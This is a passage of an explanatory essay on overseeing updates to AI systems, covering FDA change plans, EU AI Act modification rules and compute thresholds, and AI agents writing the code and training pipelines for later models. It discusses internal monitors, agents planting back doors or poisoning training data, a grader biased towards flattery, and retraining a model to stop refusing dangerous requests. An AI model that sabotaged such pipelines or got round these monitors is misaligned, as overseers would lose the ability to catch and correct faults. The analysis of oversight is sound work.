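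When something unexpected happens, the manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a revised plan or submit the changed device for review, both of which take time. If a new diabetes drug altered the appearance of the retina, the clinics could act without waiting for the manufacturer or the FDA, by having a doctor read the photographs of every patient taking the drug. But they would first have to notice that the model was misreading those patients' photographs.

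## The EU AI Act: when a changed system counts as a new one

The FDA's change plans apply only to medical devices, but the EU's AI Act has comparable rules for a much wider range of systems. It requires both kinds of oversight for "high-risk" systems. People must be able to oversee such a system while it is in use, and a substantial change requires a new assessment. The high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. The home insurer's claims system would probably fall outside these rules, because the Act's entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

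### Two duties for one hiring tool

Suppose a retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 then requires the retailer, as deployer, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

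Changes to a system come under a different rule. Before selling the system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial, much as in an FDA plan.

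Providers usually carry out the new assessment themselves, as the provider of a hiring tool does. Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve outside assessment bodies. The Act therefore separates the two procedures more clearly than it separates the people in charge of them. A provider that wants to release an update normally decides both whether the change is substantial and whether the new version passes, although national authorities can intervene later.

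### Which changes are substantial?

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, examines several changes to a hiring tool like this one. In the clearest example, a retailer starts using the tool to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification.

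Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones, or retrain it on the past year's applications, which could slightly shift the results for different demographic groups. It might adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off using controls the vendor supplied. That would change who gets an interview but not the code or the training data. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one.

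Whether a changed system counts as a new one often depends on what the provider wrote in the first assessment. The provider has a reason to describe its planned changes as broadly as it can, because it will then need fewer new assessments later. The FDA can reject a plan that is too vague, but no outside body reviews a hiring tool's assessment before the tool goes on sale.

CERRE recommends that routine updates normally stay outside the regime, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series, would benefit from that reading, though the author writes in a personal capacity. The worry is reasonable, but a new assessment can reuse earlier work. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. The Commission has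 promised guidelines on when a changed system counts as a new one, but they were still pending in June 2026.

It is also unclear how the Act treats staged rollouts. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A provider that gives a new version of a high-risk system to 1% of its customers may be testing that version, or may already have deployed a modified system. If it has deployed a modified system, the assessment would have to come before the first stage, so the provider could not use that stage's results as evidence. Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk systems on real people, but it requires a registered plan and the participants' informed consent, which would take a lot of work to arrange for a two-hour trial.

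### How the two duties connect

The Act links a system's use and its assessment in both directions. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep logs that help identify both risks and substantial modifications. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data, partly from deployers, throughout the system's life and to check that the system still meets the requirements. If recruiters overrule the hiring tool far more often after an update, the provider should learn of it and ask whether the tool's assessment still holds.

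A change to human oversight can also count as a change to the system. Ferrario and Hatherley include altered oversight workflows among the changes that may require a new assessment. If the first assessment assumed that a recruiter would read every CV the tool rejected, and the retailer later dropped that step, the system would no longer be the one the provider had assessed, even though the model was the same.

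Article 25 determines who is responsible after a change. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or adapts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk purpose, becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. A company that builds a CV filter on top of a general chatbot is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has not altered the model. The original provider must give the new one the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out such uses.

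CERRE finds no direct duty to inform the original provider on those who modify its system, so some of the provider's monitoring data may come from systems that customers have altered without its knowledge.

Monitoring matters most where several systems depend on one another. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if a patient gets worse afterwards. The second sets stricter alarm limits for patients whom the first has classed as high-risk. Suppose an update planned in advance makes the first system more accurate, and it now classes 120 patients in 1,000 as high-risk instead of 200. Eighty patients now get looser alarm limits from the second system, which nobody has changed or retested. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, so only monitoring the two together is likely to reveal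 whether nurses are getting some alarms too late.

### Which duties apply now

Most of these rules are not yet in effect. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

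| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Human oversight, logs and the duties of providers and deployers (including Articles 12, 14, 25 and 26), for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43) and monitoring after sale (Article 72) | 2 August 2026 on paper, but in practice with the rules above |
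| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |

Articles 43 and 72 apply to almost nothing for now. They are outside the postponed sections, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system have been postponed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

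Systems already on the market get a longer exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Other providers have a reason to release a product early and then leave its design alone. This could cause the kind of freeze that Babic and colleagues feared for medical AI, because a provider that makes an overdue improvement might lose its exemption.

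### Modifying someone else's model

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models have no single intended purpose, so the Act's test for substantial modification does not fit them well. Their providers must instead document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

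A company that retrains another developer's model may become a provider too. Freshfields explains that the Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and assumes there is one if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴, so a company that retrains the model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations becomes the provider of the modified model.

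If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, it should use a third of 10²³ operations as the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. For the model in the example, this would lower the threshold 30-fold, to about 3.3 × 10²² operations. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore bring some of its customers under rules that would not otherwise apply to them.

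According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and then need to document only their changes and new training data. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if the original model has systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the systemic-risk obligations, including notifying the Commission. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

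### When a developer updates its own model

The one-third threshold does not apply to the original developer, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out. The European Commission (2025) treats everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's life, so no update makes it a new model. OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4o every week, and it would still have counted as the same model. But OpenAI's duties would have continued, since a developer must keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

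The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific about models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a report on each such model explaining why its risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe the explanation no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. If it made the change deliberately, it must finish reassessing the risks before releasing the updated model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

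The first trigger depends on the developer's opinion of the update. OpenAI expected the effect of its April 2025 update to be subtle, so it might not have thought a new report was necessary. The six-month deadline is cruder but harder to avoid.

Two American states rely more on publication, and neither has to approve an update before its release. California's SB 53 requires a developer of frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53, including the report on modified versions. Developers may be tempted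 to write a lenient definition, but once it is public, outsiders can check whether they have followed it.

### Five small updates

A general-purpose model's safety can decline gradually, as the retinal model's sensitivity could. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests in a standard test when a regulator or the developer first approves it, and a rule blocks any update that lowers this score by more than 2 points. Five updates that each lower the score by 1 point would all be allowed, and the model would then refuse only 85%.

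| Version | Score | Change from the previous version | Change from the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 90 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 89 | −1 | −1 |
| Update 2 | 88 | −1 | −2 |
| Update 3 | 87 | −1 | −3 |
| Update 4 | 86 | −1 | −4 |
| Update 5 | 85 | −1 | −5 |

Every update passes against the previous version, but the third fails against the approved one.

The approved version is also a better reference point statistically. If each score comes from 1,000 separate requests, a fall from 90 to 89 is only about 0.7 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance, while a fall from 90 to 85 is about 3.4. A developer that compares each version only with the one before it may truthfully report five times that it found no significant change while the score falls from 90 to 85.

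As with notices to doctors, the developer needs to compare the updated model with both the approved version and the previous version. If one update raised the score from 90 to 96 and the next lowered it to 89, the model would be only 1 point below the approved version but 7 points below the previous one. The developer can save the approved version's answers instead of keeping the old model running, but it should mark old and new answers by the same standard.

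The AI Act leaves unclear whether an updated system should be compared with the approved version or with the version just before the update. The definition of a substantial modification refers to the initial assessment, which favours the approved version, but it concerns "a change", which a provider could read as each update separately. CERRE suggests periodically reviewing whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to providers' work. The extra work could be modest, since a provider that already tests each update would mostly need to compare the latest results with the original ones.

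The Act's requirements are also a partial safeguard, because they apply to the system as it is now, however it got there. Providers of high-risk systems must state the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use. If small updates took a hiring tool below that level, the tool would no longer match its instructions, even if no single update was substantial. This works only for qualities the provider has quantified. It would not catch a gradual shift in the kinds of applicant the tool prefers if overall accuracy stayed the same.

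Compute can build up in the same way. Five rounds of retraining that each used 10% of the original compute would each fall below the one-third threshold, but would total half the original compute. SB 53's definition of a frontier model avoids this problem by counting the operations used in later fine-tuning together with those used in the original training.

### Is compute a good measure of change?

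The compute used in a modification is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour will change. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 7 trillion tokens would have needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a company then retrained it on 10 million tokens, or 20,000 answers of 500 tokens each, the modification would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than 1/200,000 of the one-third threshold.

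Training on twenty thousand answers can change a model considerably. Kaplan made a small model behave worse by retraining it on harmful medical advice, and the edit that made Grok bring up "white genocide" used no training compute. A company could also exceed the Act's compute threshold by teaching a model Icelandic and Welsh, without making it any more dangerous.

The argument for the one-third rule is that a company can calculate the compute before it starts and a regulator can check the calculation, whereas a rule about behaviour needs tests that both accept. A low threshold would also turn thousands of small businesses into model providers. The compute rule determines only who has duties for the *model*. A company that retrains a model and uses it to rank job applicants still becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, however little compute the retraining used.

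That leaves a gap for general-purpose use. Someone could spend a few hundred euros retraining an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then offer it to the public as a general assistant. The retraining would use far less compute than the threshold, and the assistant would have no high-risk purpose. The Commission could argue that the model's systemic risk had changed significantly, since compute is only its indicator of such a change, but it has told modifiers to expect provider duties only above the threshold.

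One remedy would be to keep the compute threshold and add a second trigger based on behaviour. Anyone offering a modified model to the public would run a short standard test on it and on the original, and would have to document the modification if, say, refusals of dangerous requests fell by more than 10 percentage points. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* similarly suggests that a modifier whose changes create risks should take over part of the responsibility for managing them. The test would cost little, but the people most likely to remove a model's safeguards on purpose are the least likely to run it, so the sites that host modified models might have to run it instead.

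## AI systems that help to build and update AI systems

The AI Act's rules on modified models rest on the assumption that a company decides to make each change. At AI developers, AI agents now often make these changes. These agents can edit files, run programs and carry out long tasks by themselves. When an agent rewrites the code that will train the next model, its action is also an update. A developer that reviews everything its agents do might therefore seem to have overseen its updates too.

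### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase. Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude let them produce about four times as much.

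Claude is better at running experiments than at choosing them. In one project, Anthropic gave a team of agents the open research problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable ones. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

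People can't read everything the agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. In April, one engineer oversaw Claude as it made more than 800 fixes that cut a class of errors a thousandfold. At 15 minutes each, reading 800 fixes would take five 40-hour weeks. The fall in errors shows that the fixes worked, but not whether any of them broke something else.

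### Where an agent can affect a later model

An agent can influence the next model at several points in the update pipeline. A developer can look for mistakes by reviewing the agent's actions or by testing the resulting model. Which works better depends on the kind of mistake.

| Point | A possible mistake | Better check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | The code skips a few examples in every batch | Review the action | The model is slightly worse, but nobody has a copy trained without the bug to compare it with |
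| Data selection | A filter for abusive text also removes most text in one dialect | Test the model | The filter's rule looks sensible, and the damage appears when someone uses the dialect |
| Grading of answers | The grader slightly favours flattery | Test the model | Each grade looks defensible by itself |
| Evaluations | The program counts a crashed test as a pass | Review the action | The broken test gives the model a good score |
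| Release tooling | A new setting turns off a filter | Review the action | The model passed its tests before the mistake |

Suppose an agent that grades answers picks the more flattering of two equally good ones 55% of the time, when it should be 50%. Someone who checked 20 of its choices would expect to see 11 flattering ones instead of 10. They would need to check about 400 for the bias to reach two standard errors. Training can use far more grades than that, and the finished model may flatter users often enough for a simple test to show it.

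Testing a model is much less useful when the test itself is wrong. A developer can guard against this by running each altered evaluation on an old model with a known score. Mistakes in release settings can be just as hard to detect from a model's test results. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking of dangerous content and logging. An agent with access to such settings could make the same mistake.

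If a test reveals a fault in a new model, the developer still has to find which change caused it. If there have been 1,000 changes since the last good version, the developer could undo half of them, retrain, retest, and keep halving the set of possible causes. That would take about ten training runs, which is feasible for a small trial model but not for a leading one. A good record of what each agent changed, and why, can narrow the search before any retraining.

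### Who reviews changes that AI has written

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to the codebase, called a pull request, for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed the company's checks on pull requests under monitoring. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) listed them under "Blocking interventions", which suggests that a review can now stop a change as well as record a concern about it.

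It is less clear whether a person must also approve changes. Anthropic says that engineers direct and review Claude's code and that human review has become a bottleneck, so people evidently still do a good deal of it. But *When AI builds itself* does not say that a person must approve every change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz infers from the August report that people no longer do most of the reviews.

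According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also uses AI to check other parts of the pipeline. A Claude Mythos model examines reinforcement learning tasks for any that might reward seeking power. Automated monitors review records of agents' work inside the company, and researchers read roughly 50 of the most worrying sessions each week. Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with the published principles for Claude. It intends to have this in place by the time its models reach its threshold for automated research.

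The August report's section on misalignment concerns deliberate harm, such as an agent planting a back door in code or poisoning a later model's training data, and excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objects to this exclusion, citing recent incidents at OpenAI that he says included an accidental corruption of the training pipeline. His objection is strong for someone overseeing updates. CrowdStrike's faulty update was an accident, and a developer whose agents make thousands of changes should expect far more accidents than sabotage.

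### Assessing a model that stays inside the company

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. A check that applies only on public release would therefore not cover Model 2, even though the model could help to build every later Claude. There will also be no outside customers to notice its faults.

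Anthropic reviews a model before deploying it internally. It staged the internal rollout of Model 2, starting with a limited deployment in places with better controls. But according to Mowshowitz, the internal review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among senior people. Most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model, which weakens it for the same reasons that apply to any update.

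Anthropic also tries to judge how far its models could replace its researchers. This had become hard by the February report, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The models were scoring near the maximum on the existing tests, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. By August, Anthropic had a harder test, based on finding the causes of past technical problems at the company. Model 2 solved 62.8% of them and Mythos Preview 54.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

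Anthropic's threshold for concern is reached when AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress, and in August the company judged that its models had not reached it. According to METR's later findings, summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR therefore considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, also rates the risk from automated research as low, because the model remains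 well below the level of the company's human researchers.

Outsiders can check these judgements only as far as the developer allows. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its November assessment, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate reason, which was to avoid helping other developers speed up, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

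### When the reviewer is a close relative

In a retrospective test, Anthropic estimated that having Claude review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The company's existing checks had missed these bugs.

But that figure may not apply to code that Claude wrote. Anthropic presents the result as Claude catching mistakes that its engineers had missed. A human author and an AI reviewer are likely to have different weaknesses. As Claude writes more of the code, the author and reviewer are more often two models from the same family, which learned from similar data and may misunderstand the same things.

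Suppose agents make 10,000 changes, of which 100 contain a serious bug, and a reviewer catches 80% of the bugs it can recognise. In the second row of the table, half of the bugs are of a kind that no model in the family recognises.

| | Bugs left after one review | Bugs left after two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with unrelated weaknesses | 20 | 4 |
| Reviewers with a shared blind spot | 60 | 52 |

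If the reviewers share a blind spot, the second review removes only eight more bugs. The developer may not realise this, because two approvals look like stronger evidence than one. The developer can plant known bugs to measure how many the reviewers catch, but it can only plant kinds of bugs that somebody has thought of.

A model from another company would probably have different blind spots, but the developer would have to show its most valuable code to a competitor's model. Ordinary software tests are an easier safeguard because they run the code and don't depend on anyone's opinion of it, as long as the same agent didn't write both the code and the tests. The developer could then save its few human reviewers for changes to training, evaluations and the reviewing system itself.

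Reviewers from the same family are not necessarily lenient. The August report includes Claude's own review of Anthropic's risk assessment. According to Mowshowitz, the review raised the concern that a company tends to manage whatever it knows it will measure. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair. But this shows only that Claude can find some weaknesses, not that it has no blind spots. Blind spots are more dangerous if a fault can pass from one model to the next. *When AI builds itself* warns that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors.

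### Agents that change themselves in use

A deployer can face a smaller version of the same problem without training anything. Many agents can save notes, write instructions for recurring tasks, or add tools such as a short program that reads invoices. Each addition changes how the system will behave, even though nobody has released a new version.

Suppose the insurer's claims agent saves 40 general notes among its 10,000 daily actions. One day it writes that photographs from a certain repair firm need no second check. The note affects 500 claims a day, and the agent wrongly pays five of them. Staff who review the usual 2% of actions will probably miss the note. On average, they will first see a wrong payment after about ten days, when the insurer has made about 50, and even then they may not connect the payment with the note.

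The insurer could instead have staff read all 40 notes before the agent uses them, and keep its other 160 daily reviews for ordinary actions. For a fault unrelated to any note, the average number of errors before a reviewer sees one would rise from 50 to about 62. That increase is small compared with the benefit of checking every note, since one note can affect hundreds of claims a day. Notes about a single claim, such as the date a pipe burst, could skip this step because they cannot affect other customers.

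Reading notes one at a time will not catch those that are harmless alone but harmful together. The insurer can test for this by running its archived claims every week through a copy of the system that has all the current notes. It should use a copy because the test could add notes to the live system. The insurer should also save the whole memory each night so that it can restore an earlier state if something goes wrong.

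New tools need closer review because they may come with new permissions. A program that reads invoices is fairly safe if it can only read files, but much less safe if it can also send email.

### Seven stages for a new skill

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a full procedure for systems that gain new abilities while in use. They worked with a simulated robot arm whose skills (grasping, aligning and placing objects) are separate modules. The agent that chooses among the skills stays the same. Every new version of a skill goes through seven stages.

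| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Registration | The system records the new version and its origin but does not use it |
| 2. Compatibility validation | Automated checks compare it with the current version and the rules in force |
| 3. Sandbox evaluation | It performs test tasks in isolation, some with added noise or delays |
| 4. Shadow deployment | It receives live inputs alongside the current version but controls nothing |
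| 5. Gated activation | It takes over if it has passed, sometimes only with human approval |
| 6. Online monitoring | The system watches for unusual behaviour |
| 7. Rollback and audit | The old version returns if necessary, and the system keeps a record |

The compatibility checks test whether the rest of the system can still call the skill, whether existing rules cover everything the skill may do, whether it behaves as expected, and whether the system can recover if it fails. The last check is easy to overlook because a new version may work better than the old one but remove something that the rollback procedure needs.

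Qin and colleagues created 18 good upgrades and 24 faulty ones to test the checks. The checks accepted all the good ones and rejected 18 of the faulty ones. The other six were close to the limits, and the researchers report that later stages caught them. Shadow deployment caught 40% of the regressions found before activation, and the sandbox alone had missed that 40%.

They then compared three policies over six rounds of upgrades, with 15 runs of each.

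| Final round | No upgrades | Every upgrade installed immediately | Seven-stage procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The safety gain is large, but the procedure may also give up much of the benefit of upgrading. Qin and colleagues conclude that it preserved most of that benefit, but by their figures it kept 1.9 of the 7.4 percentage points, or about a quarter. The difference in completed tasks between the two upgrade policies was not statistically significant, so the true loss could be smaller or larger.

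Other details also call for caution. The researchers designed the faults to match the four kinds of check, which probably made them easier to catch than the faults a real developer would meet. Their description of the set-up gives five runs of eight rounds, and a five-run comparison elsewhere puts unsafe activations without the procedure at 40%. Rollback succeeded only about 80% of the time, so a deployer should not treat it as a guarantee. In a further test under three sets of safety rules, the procedure stopped every faulty upgrade but apparently also rejected 54% to 64% of the good ones. (The paper labels these figures false acceptances, which can't be right if no faulty upgrade got through.)

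### Does the distinction collapse?

If an agent's action can be an update, a developer may not need separate mechanisms for overseeing actions and updates. One log can record every action, and one reviewer can examine a change to training code the same way as an email to a customer. Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan is close to this, since one search of the logs would cover both suspicious behaviour and unsuitable training data. A single mechanism would also avoid arguments over which actions count as updates and prevent actions from escaping review because someone miscategorised them.

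Qin and colleagues give a contrary example. A new version of the grasping skill succeeds more often, but it grips 40% harder and skips an optional alignment check that the rollback procedure relied on. Each grasp stays within the force limit, so a monitor that checks actions one at a time approves them all, yet the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%. They argue that only comparing the two versions before activation would reveal the problem.

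A monitor that counted anomalies could raise an alarm on the first day, because 18 in 100 grasps is about six standard deviations above the expected 5. But it would need the old version's normal rate, so it too would be comparing versions. By the time it raised the alarm, the robot might have lost its means of recovery.

When agents build a model, a reviewer can approve each of 1,000 changes to the data, code and grading and still not know how the resulting model will behave, because it did not exist during the review. Somebody has to test the model as a whole before it replaces the old one. This test can use the same staff and logs as the review of actions, but it has to happen after the model is built and check how the model behaves rather than whether each change is acceptable.

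Changes to the system therefore need their own approval gate even more when agents make them. Agents make changes faster than people can read them, and often without a release that would prompt anyone to look. The gate should apply to any action whose effects outlast the task, whether the agent edits training code or saves a note about a repair firm. It also needs separation of duties, because it would be pointless if an agent could approve its own changes.

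A gate of this kind is easiest to build when the parts that change are small and separate. Qin and colleagues keep the central agent fixed because, if it changed together with its skills, it would be hard to tell which had caused a fault or what to restore. They acknowledge that a single model trained to do everything would have no separate skills to compare or replace. A developer whose agents retrain such a model has to test the whole model after each update and, if something is wrong, can only restore the whole previous version.
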